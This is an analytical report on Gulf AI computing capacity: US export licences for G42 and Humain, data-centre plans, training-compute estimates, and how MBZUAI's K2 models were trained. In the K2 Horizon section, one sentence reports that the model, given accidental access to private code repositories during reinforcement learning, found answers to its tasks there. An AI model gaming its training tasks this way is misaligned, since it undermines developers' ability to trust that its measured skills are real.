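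American export law applies to Nvidia's chips even after they leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which buyers need a licence and what conditions they must meet.

| Date | American decision or plan | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Draft agreement with the UAE | 100,000 chips a year | Not covered |
| October 2025 | First licences under the UAE agreement | None | Not covered |
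| November 2025 | Authorisations for both companies | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| July 2026 | New export rule for the UAE | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Not covered |
| November 2026 | Rule on data centres with Chinese customers | Licence needed if a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies | Same |

Before the November 2025 authorisations, Washington had been reluctant to let state-backed Gulf companies buy such chips directly. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the limit is set in GB300 equivalents, a company that chooses a more powerful model can buy fewer chips. By the conversion above, 35,000 chips need about 110 megawatts.

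The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor whether they did. The statement did not list the requirements.

G42 said it would run the chips under controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 developed these controls itself, and they are approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The announced purpose of the American conditions is to keep the chips secure and away from unauthorised users. There is no public indication that these conditions restrict what kind of model G42 may train.

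### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export controls, which includes NATO members and other allies. It cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for American operations against Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not in that group, and the UAE is the only member that does not belong to the international export control regimes (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

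The UAE did not get unlimited access for every buyer, however. The text of the rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempts organisations on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

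An exporter can ship without a licence only if both the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The investment company MGX is not on it, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

The status of the other two Abu Dhabi developers is less certain. The list does not include the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) or MBZUAI, the university that runs the Institute of Foundation Models. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. TII might qualify as part of a government body, but a university funded by government grants probably would not.

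Either could apply for approval, and the US Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days. They could also rent chips over the internet. American export law has generally treated the company that runs the chips as their user, rather than the customers who rent them. A university in Abu Dhabi can therefore use powerful chips without importing any, but it depends on a cloud company for continued access.

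G42's own exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To stay on the list after that date, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply for approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define that phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or having mostly American owners.

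Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. A sale might help G42 meet the condition, although the rule doesn't guarantee that having American shareholders would be enough. If G42 became an American company, it would have easier access to chips, but Abu Dhabi would have a weaker claim to that computing power.

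The rule ended a long argument inside the US government over G42, partly about whether it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system left no room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on other grounds as well, accusing the Emirati royal behind G42 of secretly buying 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

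With that much opposition, G42 can't count on the exemption lasting. It has good reason to buy chips before April 2027, because the rule limits how long it has to buy them but not how many it can buy.

### Humain's contracts in Saudi Arabia

Humain's announced plans are larger than Abu Dhabi's. In September 2026 it chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor joined early, when the design and price are normally still open. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast.

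The financed amounts are much smaller. On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million together. One provides up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, which is about 8,000 chips by the conversion above. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections for as much as 1 gigawatt, 40 times what the chips would draw, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

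The order makes sense for a company that hopes to attract tenants, because a site with a working grid connection is valuable to an American cloud company. It is less useful to Humain's own model builders, who need chips as well as power to train models.

Several large customers or partners have a claim on the capacity:

- **xAI.** In November 2025 Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts.
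- **Amazon.** Its cloud business, AWS, confirmed 50 megawatts of capacity for Humain by 2028 in a cluster called the AI Zone, according to Rijo (2026), in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*.
- **An unnamed American customer.** It is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October 2026 expansion with Nvidia, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported.
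- **AMD and Cisco.** They joined a further expansion in August 2026, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, but as suppliers of equipment they may not need much computing power for themselves.

At Stargate UAE's budget of $30 million per megawatt, 50 megawatts would cost about $1.5 billion, far less than Amazon's $5.3 billion. The $5.3 billion presumably also pays for other things, such as the ordinary AWS cloud region that was to open in Saudi Arabia in December 2026. It is unclear how much of the 50 megawatts Humain would be free to use for its own models.

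The division of computing power is clearest in the Nvidia expansion, where the American customer gets 50 megawatts and 34 remain, enough for about 11,000 chips. Humain has said the expansion is meant to widen access for businesses, developers and others, so it will probably rent out much of the remainder too. Deliveries were to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027.

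A data centre's announced power capacity can be far more than the chips announced for it would use. In May 2025, Nvidia said it would sell Humain more than 18,000 Blackwell chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). That many chips would use about 56 megawatts, or about a ninth of the centre's power.

Humain still needs licences because the July rule applies only to the UAE. Its two Nvidia deals total about 45,000 chips, more than the 35,000 authorised in November 2025. A customer's licence may cover some of the chips, and the two orders may overlap. Otherwise, Humain will need more licences to install everything it has announced. The terms of any licences it has received since 2025 are not public.

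### Data centres with Chinese customers

Chinese companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent them in other countries. A Chinese laboratory could send its data and code to a foreign data centre, train a model there and download it without importing a chip.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it requires licences to supply the chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they install them. This requirement left data centres with other owners free to serve Chinese tenants.

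The US Commerce Department finalised a new AI export rule in mid-November 2026 (Combs 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The rule is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the department is still collecting comments, so the department may still change the details.

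The new rule probably limits G42 despite its exemption. Under the July rule, a place on the approved list does not override licence requirements based on how a buyer uses the chips or who the end user is. A requirement that depends on a data centre's Chinese customers seems to be one of these. The practical effect on G42 may be small, because it had already promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology.

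Under the rule, Humain loses a group of possible large tenants. This could leave slightly more computing power for local developers, but a data-centre owner that loses a Chinese customer is more likely to look for another paying customer.

### War damage and changes to the campus

In March 2026, the month after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

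Stargate UAE is an obvious target for Iran. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

The UAE has been changing its plans as a result. Four sources told Reuters that the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and extra power and cooling systems. They might also put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 said work on the campus was going ahead as planned and its details were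 under continuous review.

The first phase has gone ahead, and its first two buildings were finished within the year G42 had promised. The remaining 4 gigawatts are more likely to be delayed. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable, but several protected sites will almost certainly cost more than one open campus in the desert. The chips in a very large training run must also exchange data constantly, which is easier within one site than between several.

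Infighting in the American government also slowed the project before July 2026 by holding up chips that Washington had promised to the Gulf, according to Leber and colleagues, while the attacks made construction difficult and dangerous.

### Announced, licensed, installed and locally controlled capacity

In the table, capacity counts as locally controlled if a Gulf company can decide what the chips work on. The rows partly overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity twice. The megawatt figures for G42's and Humain's licences are based on 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

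| Capacity | Announced | Licensed | Installed by early December 2026 | Locally controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | OpenAI and Oracle need no licence | Buildings for 200 MW; number of chips not public | None announced |
| Rest of the UAE–US project | 4 GW, probably on several sites | Depends on the tenant; approved organisations need no licence | None reported | Not public |
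| Microsoft's addition in the UAE | 200 MW | Microsoft needs no licence | Not public | None announced |
| G42's own chips | 100,000 a year in the 2025 draft deal (about 310 MW) | 35,000 GB300 equivalents in 2025 (about 110 MW); no numerical limit from July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | Not public | Whatever G42 has installed and not rented out; amount not public |
| Humain's two largest campuses | 7.5 GW | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for the whole company (about 110 MW); later licences not public | Not public | Not public |
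| Humain's October 2026 expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | Not public | Not public; deliveries due from the fourth quarter | At most 34 MW |
| AWS capacity for Humain | 50 MW by 2028 | Not public | None reported | Not public |

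## What the local share of chips could train

In 2025 the US government authorised 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. Either company's chips, working together for 90 days, could do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. This is nearly 50 times what the Institute of Foundation Models used to pre-train K2-V2, its 70-billion-parameter model of 2025, and about half the compute of the largest publicly known training run. But a company that divided its chips between customers, experiments and training as OpenAI does would have less than a quarter of them for final training runs.

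### From power to training compute

The calculation has two steps:

chips = power / power per chip, including cooling

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

**Power per chip.** SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm, lists 2.12 kilowatts of power per GB300. The chip itself can draw 1.4 kilowatts, and the rest is its share of the power used by ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Humain's plans implied 3.1 kilowatts per chip, perhaps because they include spare capacity.

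A GB300 can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. NVIDIA advertises twice that speed, but reaching it requires skipping half of the multiplications, which training normally can't do.

**Utilisation** is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and whole runs stop when parts fail. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on older Nvidia chips, but those figures exclude interruptions. Assuming 35% leaves some room for interruptions.

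**Time.** Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

For the 35,000 authorised chips, the result is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The second case is the 200 megawatts that Nagraj reported for Stargate UAE's first two buildings. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate them, so this case shows what a site of that size could do if one developer had all of it:

200,000 kW / 2.12 kW ≈ 94,000 chips

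94,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the result would fall to 4.4 × 10²⁶.

Utilisation and the number format change the results more than the power figure does. Storing numbers in 8 bits doubles the peak speed, but the larger rounding errors can spoil a training run. The table gives the compute for 90 days in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Utilisation | 35,000 chips, 16-bit | 35,000 chips, 8-bit | 94,000 chips, 16-bit | 94,000 chips, 8-bit |
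|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 35% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 18.3 |

Training in 8 bits is usually less than twice as fast as training in 16 bits. The arithmetic speeds up but the network between chips doesn't, and developers keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding errors in 16 bits, so utilisation tends to fall.

The GB300 is faster still with 4-bit numbers, at 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. According to SemiAnalysis, this speed and the larger memory are its main improvements over the previous model, the GB200, which is just as fast in 8 and 16 bits. In theory, 35,000 chips could do 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 4-bit format at 35% utilisation. But training a very large model in 4 bits is newer and riskier, so 4-bit speeds are a poor basis for planning.

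A Gulf state could afford a run of this size. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour for a very large owner and $5.00 at retail prices, so using 35,000 of them for 90 days would cost between $175 million and $380 million. Even the higher figure is about a seventh of the cash Aramco is putting into Humain in 2026.

### What Gulf developers have used so far

The Institute of Foundation Models pre-trained K2-V2 on 12.25 trillion tokens, according to the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025). The model is dense, so all 70 billion parameters count:

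6 × 70 billion × 12.25 trillion ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 35% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could do that much arithmetic in about two days, but they could not train K2-V2 that fast. The K2 Team adjusted the model's parameters 1.25 million times, each time after processing a batch of 9.8 million tokens. Spread over 35,000 chips, a batch would give each chip only 280 tokens, and to finish in two days the chips would have to combine their results seven times a second. They would be idle most of the time, waiting for each other's results. A cluster this large is much more useful for training a bigger model on bigger batches than for repeating an old run quickly.

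TII released its largest model, Falcon 180B, in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

K2 Horizon has 23 billion active parameters according to the Institute's model card, and 26.67 billion according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*. Each trillion training tokens therefore took 1.4 to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Large open-weight models of recent years have typically used 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If K2 Horizon did too, its pre-training took between 2 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as K2-V2's. Yet K2 Horizon scored about 30 points more on the Intelligence Index than the Institute's previous model. Most of that gain probably came from better design, better data and better post-training, including reinforcement learning. The compute estimate excludes post-training.

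The largest known Gulf training run may be Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is now a minority owner of Humain. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and Metabrain was the only one from the Gulf. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its parameters and data, and marked the estimate as imprecise.

### Frontier runs and legal thresholds

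The leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If a developer discloses too little about its chips or data, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The last column of the table shows how long 35,000 GB300s would need in 16-bit format at 35% utilisation.

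| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Jais, first version (G42) | 3 × 10²² | 17 minutes |
| Falcon 180B (TII) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 days |
| K2-V2 (Institute of Foundation Models) | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 days |
| K2 Horizon (Institute of Foundation Models) | 2–6 × 10²⁴, if trained on 15–40 trillion tokens | 1–2 days |
| **EU threshold** | 10²⁵ | 4 days |
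| Metabrain (Aramco) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 days |
| **California threshold** | 10²⁶ | 38 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 57 days |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 174 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 189 days |
| Possible frontier run of late 2026 | 1–5 × 10²⁷ | 1–5 years |

Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The last row is a rough estimate, which can be reached in two ways. The first is to extrapolate from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and 17 months of growth at that rate would give about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

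That may be too high, because the leading companies have not simply trained ever larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An estimate in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute for pre-training and a similar amount for reinforcement learning. That is a total of 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP per model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If their training runs have grown in proportion, a late-2026 model would have taken between 1 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

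The legal thresholds are much lower. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. It calls every general-purpose model above that threshold a "frontier model", regardless of how well it performs.

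A Gulf developer could easily pass the EU's threshold, the lower of the two. K2-V2 used about half that much compute, and a training run on 35,000 chips would pass the threshold within the first week and California's, 10²⁶ FLOP, in the sixth. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

A model that falls below a compute threshold can still be capable. K2 Horizon is far more capable than the original GPT-4, although its pre-training probably took less than a third as much compute.

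### How much would be left for a final run

The 90-day estimates assume that every chip is used for one successful training run, but no large AI company uses its chips that way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

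A developer that divided 35,000 chips the same way would have fewer than 8,750 for final runs. In 90 days, those chips could perform at most 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, below California's, and about an eighth of Grok 4's total.

A Gulf developer might manage with fewer experiments, since it can copy published methods. Frontier companies can't skip these experiments, according to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, because they want to be sure a method is right before they commit to a long and expensive run. A developer that skips them saves chips but is more likely to waste the big run. G42 and Humain would find it harder to cut back on serving customers, because renting out computing power is part of their business.

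Reinforcement learning takes a further share of the compute. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating, so utilisation is usually lower than in pre-training. If reinforcement learning needs as much compute as pre-training, as the forum estimate suggests for the leading models, only half of the remaining compute is left for pre-training.

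The chips also have to be in one connected cluster. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 35,000 chips fill about 490 racks. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with others in its rack but only about 100 with chips in other racks. Developers can plan around that difference within one site, but distance makes it worse, so the UAE's likely move to several sites would make a very large run harder. An export licence for 35,000 chips doesn't show where they are or how many tenants share them, and a developer can't combine a few hundred spare chips in each of several data centres into a frontier training run.

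The leading companies have far more chips to divide up. Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit format. By that measure, 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s.

| Organisation | Compute in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| G42 or Humain, 2025 authorisation | 88,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| The 200-megawatt buildings, if full | 235,000 |
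| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |

The American figures are median estimates, and Epoch AI's range for OpenAI in 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even at the low end, OpenAI had 14 times as much compute as the 2025 authorisation allowed G42. The American companies have grown since then. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, while 35,000 GB300s would cost at most $380 million for 90 days.

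### Is computing power still the limit?

There is a good case that compute isn't the main obstacle. No Gulf developer is known to have trained a model with more than about a twentieth of the compute that 35,000 chips could supply in 90 days. Their owners can afford a 90-day run on that many chips, and G42 can buy chips without a numerical limit until April 2027. Chinese laboratories can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, yet their best models are closer to the frontier than Abu Dhabi's. If compute were the main obstacle, the Chinese models should be further behind. On this view, the Gulf developers lack people, data and well-tested methods.

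On the other side, the Institute of Foundation Models has the Gulf's strongest model, but G42 and Humain hold the American authorisations for the chips, and both have paying customers to serve. How many chips either company could keep free for three months is not public. What remains after experiments and reinforcement learning might support a training run several times larger than K2-V2's. That would be a big step for the Institute but still far short of the leading companies' runs.

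A Gulf developer probably has enough compute to build a better K2 Horizon, but 35,000 chips would not be enough to match the frontier of late 2026. A single run of 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, in 8-bit format at 35% utilisation, would need between 73,000 and 370,000 GB300s and 160 to 780 megawatts. Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt could power that many chips, but its operators are OpenAI and Oracle. G42 would have to buy at least twice as many chips as its 2025 authorisation covered and keep them in one place, without renting them out.

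## Training from scratch in Abu Dhabi: the K2 and Falcon models

The Institute of Foundation Models can train a competent language model from scratch, and it has published more about its methods than almost any other developer. But it relied on American and Chinese models to generate much of K2 Horizon's training text, and the chips that trained K2 Horizon may be outside the UAE. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) has moved away from very large models since 2023 and now builds small ones.

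| Model | Release | Starting point | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba | 32 billion | Alibaba did the pre-training |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | From scratch | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | K2-V2 | 70 billion | None beyond K2-V2's |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | From scratch | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 trillion (smallest), 15.1 trillion (largest), 22 trillion (the rest) |

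### K2 Think: post-training an Alibaba model

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The model had not been tuned for reasoning, so they could test their whole recipe on it, and it was small enough for quick experiments. They wanted to learn how best to extend the Institute's own models. The researchers already had experience, since K2 belongs to an older family of open models called LLM360.

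K2 Think's developers first trained the model to imitate long worked solutions from a public dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first half of a single pass through the data. They then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and three other areas. When a user asks K2 Think a question, a second model writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best.

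Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model's score on a mathematics competition by only 5%, compared with nearly 40% when Cheng and colleagues applied it directly to Alibaba's base model. The fine-tuned model still scored higher, but the team suspected that heavy fine-tuning had left it less able to try other ways of reasoning. They also cut the maximum answer length from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens for the first part of reinforcement learning. This made the model worse, and restoring the old limit did not fully reverse the damage.

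### K2-V2: building the base model

For K2-V2, the Institute had to do the part that Alibaba had done for K2 Think. Its report, *K2-V2*, describes the steps.

The main source of training data was TxT360, the Institute's own collection of web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, patents and other text. The team took 99 snapshots of the web from the public archive Common Crawl, filtered out low-quality pages and removed duplicates. This left 6.4 billion documents with more than 3.5 trillion words. Removing duplicates let the team choose which documents to repeat during training, and it repeated the better ones. It judged quality partly by how many years a page had stayed online.

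The team then had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from the French company Mistral, write questions and answers based on these documents, about 950 billion words in all. The answers were already in the documents, which is probably why such a small model was good enough. The team also added code, mathematics and Arabic text.

The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Small experiments suggested a batch of 1,136 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. The team used 1,200 sequences, or 9.8 million tokens, because that number suited its hardware. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. The team set the peak rate at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ after looking at its own small runs and at Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size. A third setting, weight decay, pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step.

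These settings affect one another, so the team combined them in a single number, τ:

τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

τ = 9.8 million / (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 12.25 trillion) ≈ 0.107

The finished parameters therefore mostly reflect roughly the last tenth of the adjustments. The team found the best τ for small models and used a published formula to scale it to the large one, which takes much less compute than testing settings at full size. During the main run, training stalled when the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team changed its plan and stopped lowering the rate at that point.

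**Mid-training** continues next-token prediction on more selective data. The Institute used it to teach K2-V2 to handle long documents and to reason, partly with worked solutions to mathematics problems. Most developers leave reasoning until post-training, but the Institute introduced it earlier so that reinforcement learning could strengthen useful habits the model already had. Good long documents are scarce, so the team supplemented them with synthetic ones. It also kept the learning rate low to preserve what the model had already learned.

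**Supervised fine-tuning**, or training on example conversations, came last. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, generated most of the answers in the Institute's dataset of 9.5 million conversations. It generated them at low, medium or high reasoning effort so that K2-V2 would learn to work at all three levels.

K2 Think V2 is this model with two added rounds of reinforcement learning. The first lasted about 200 steps and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, and the second lasted 50 steps and allowed up to 64,000. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience tests, K2-V2 gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 89% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figure for K2 Think V2 was 52%.

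### K2 Horizon: more synthetic text and a new training process

The team pre-trained K2-V2 mostly on natural text. For K2 Horizon, it used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, according to *K2-Horizon*. GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved about 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B rewrote many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote 259 million programming tasks.

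Synthetic text on this scale can become repetitive, so the team randomly varied the topic, difficulty and style of each request and based many of the texts on web documents. It did not check most of the answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sound work and that discarding it would waste them.

To choose the data mix, the team trained 33 small models on each of three mixes and used the results to forecast how larger models would score. The mix with the most question-and-answer data scored best at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 31 billion it was forecast to come last and the mix with the most web text to come first. The Institute followed the forecast, which could be wrong because it extrapolated to about 340 times as many training tokens as the largest small run used.

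The 375-billion-parameter flagship was difficult to train. Its prediction error sometimes jumped, and 40 times the Institute resumed from an earlier saved copy rather than the latest one. It once resumed from the same copy more than 40 times before an engineer went further back and got past the problem. A company can buy the chips for such a run, but its engineers learn to fix these problems mainly through practice.

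After mid-training, the Institute used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the flagship, for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. It then combined their parameters into one model in a few minutes. Training the versions separately let teams work on different clusters and kept one subject's training from harming another's. The Institute also accidentally gave the practice environments access to its private code repositories, where the model found answers to its tasks.

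The final stage was supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, with most examples coming from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This stage appears to have added more than reinforcement learning did. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 15.9% to 20.0% with the specialists, and to 32.0% by release. This is strong evidence that K2 Horizon's abilities depend on better models from other developers.

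The teachers' abilities are not a strict upper limit, however. In one experiment, the model that generated the examples solved 54% of about 169,000 tasks. For the tasks it failed, the Institute added an adviser model that could see the reference solution and give hints without revealing it. With these hints, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose to 73%. This method works only if the Institute already has a solution or a reliable test.

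### Design of the K2 Horizon models

The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers, the first three of which are dense. In each of the others, a router sends every token to eight of 192 expert sub-networks, and one further expert processes all tokens. This design follows published work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Institute also took the dimensions of three of its dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3.

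The flagship was the Institute's largest model by parameters, but it did not take the most compute to train. Because so few experts process each token, pre-training took only about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of K2-V2's total and about half as much as the 32-billion-parameter dense model in the flagship's own family.

**Mixture of value attention** extends the idea of experts to another part of the network. In the attention part of a language model, each token collects information from earlier tokens. What an earlier token passes on is called its value, and a single matrix normally computes it. In the Institute's version, a router picks four of 64 matrices for each token and combines their results:

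value = sum over the 4 chosen experts of (router weight × SiLU(token × expert matrix))

SiLU is a simple curved function. Without it, the combination would be equivalent to one matrix that changes with the token, and the experts would add less. The model stores only the combined value, so the method needs no extra memory for long texts.

MBZUAI presented the new attention as one of K2 Horizon's main innovations, but only the 36-billion-parameter model uses it. At the end of pre-training, that model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points below the dense 32-billion model on four tests, while using about a seventh as many active parameters. The comparison doesn't show how much the new attention contributed, because the 36-billion model also uses ordinary mixture of experts, which saves computation by itself.

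**Diffusion distillation** makes a finished model write faster. The Institute adds a small set of extra parameters that drafts several tokens at once instead of one at a time. These parameters turn random tokens into a draft, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The original model then checks the whole draft in one pass.

If the draft gave a token probability q and the original model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token in a way that corrects the error, so the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the original model had written it alone. Training teaches the drafting parameters to match the original model's predictions, so this kind of distillation involves no other developer's model.

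The Institute made these additions for the 0.9- and 7-billion-parameter models. At launch, MBZUAI said the technique made models roughly three times as fast. *K2-Horizon*, published in November, measured smaller speedups of 2.2 times for the 7-billion-parameter model with a single user, 1.5 times with 64 simultaneous requests, and about 1.2 times for the smallest model.

Training for the 0.9-billion-parameter model included **multi-teacher distillation**. Reinforcement learning in mathematics alone made the model's answers too uniform and its scores fell, so the Institute alternated between mathematics and programming. It then trained separate specialists in science and in following instructions, and merged them. In the last step, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the predictions that several teachers, presumably the specialists, made for them. This helps because the model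 practises on its own mistakes, while ordinary imitation shows it only the teacher's text.

### Staff and hardware

It is unclear how the Institute divides its researchers between Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, but some of the technical leadership is in California. Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory, and Eric Xing, the university's president, are the two contacts for both the K2-V2 and K2 Horizon reports.

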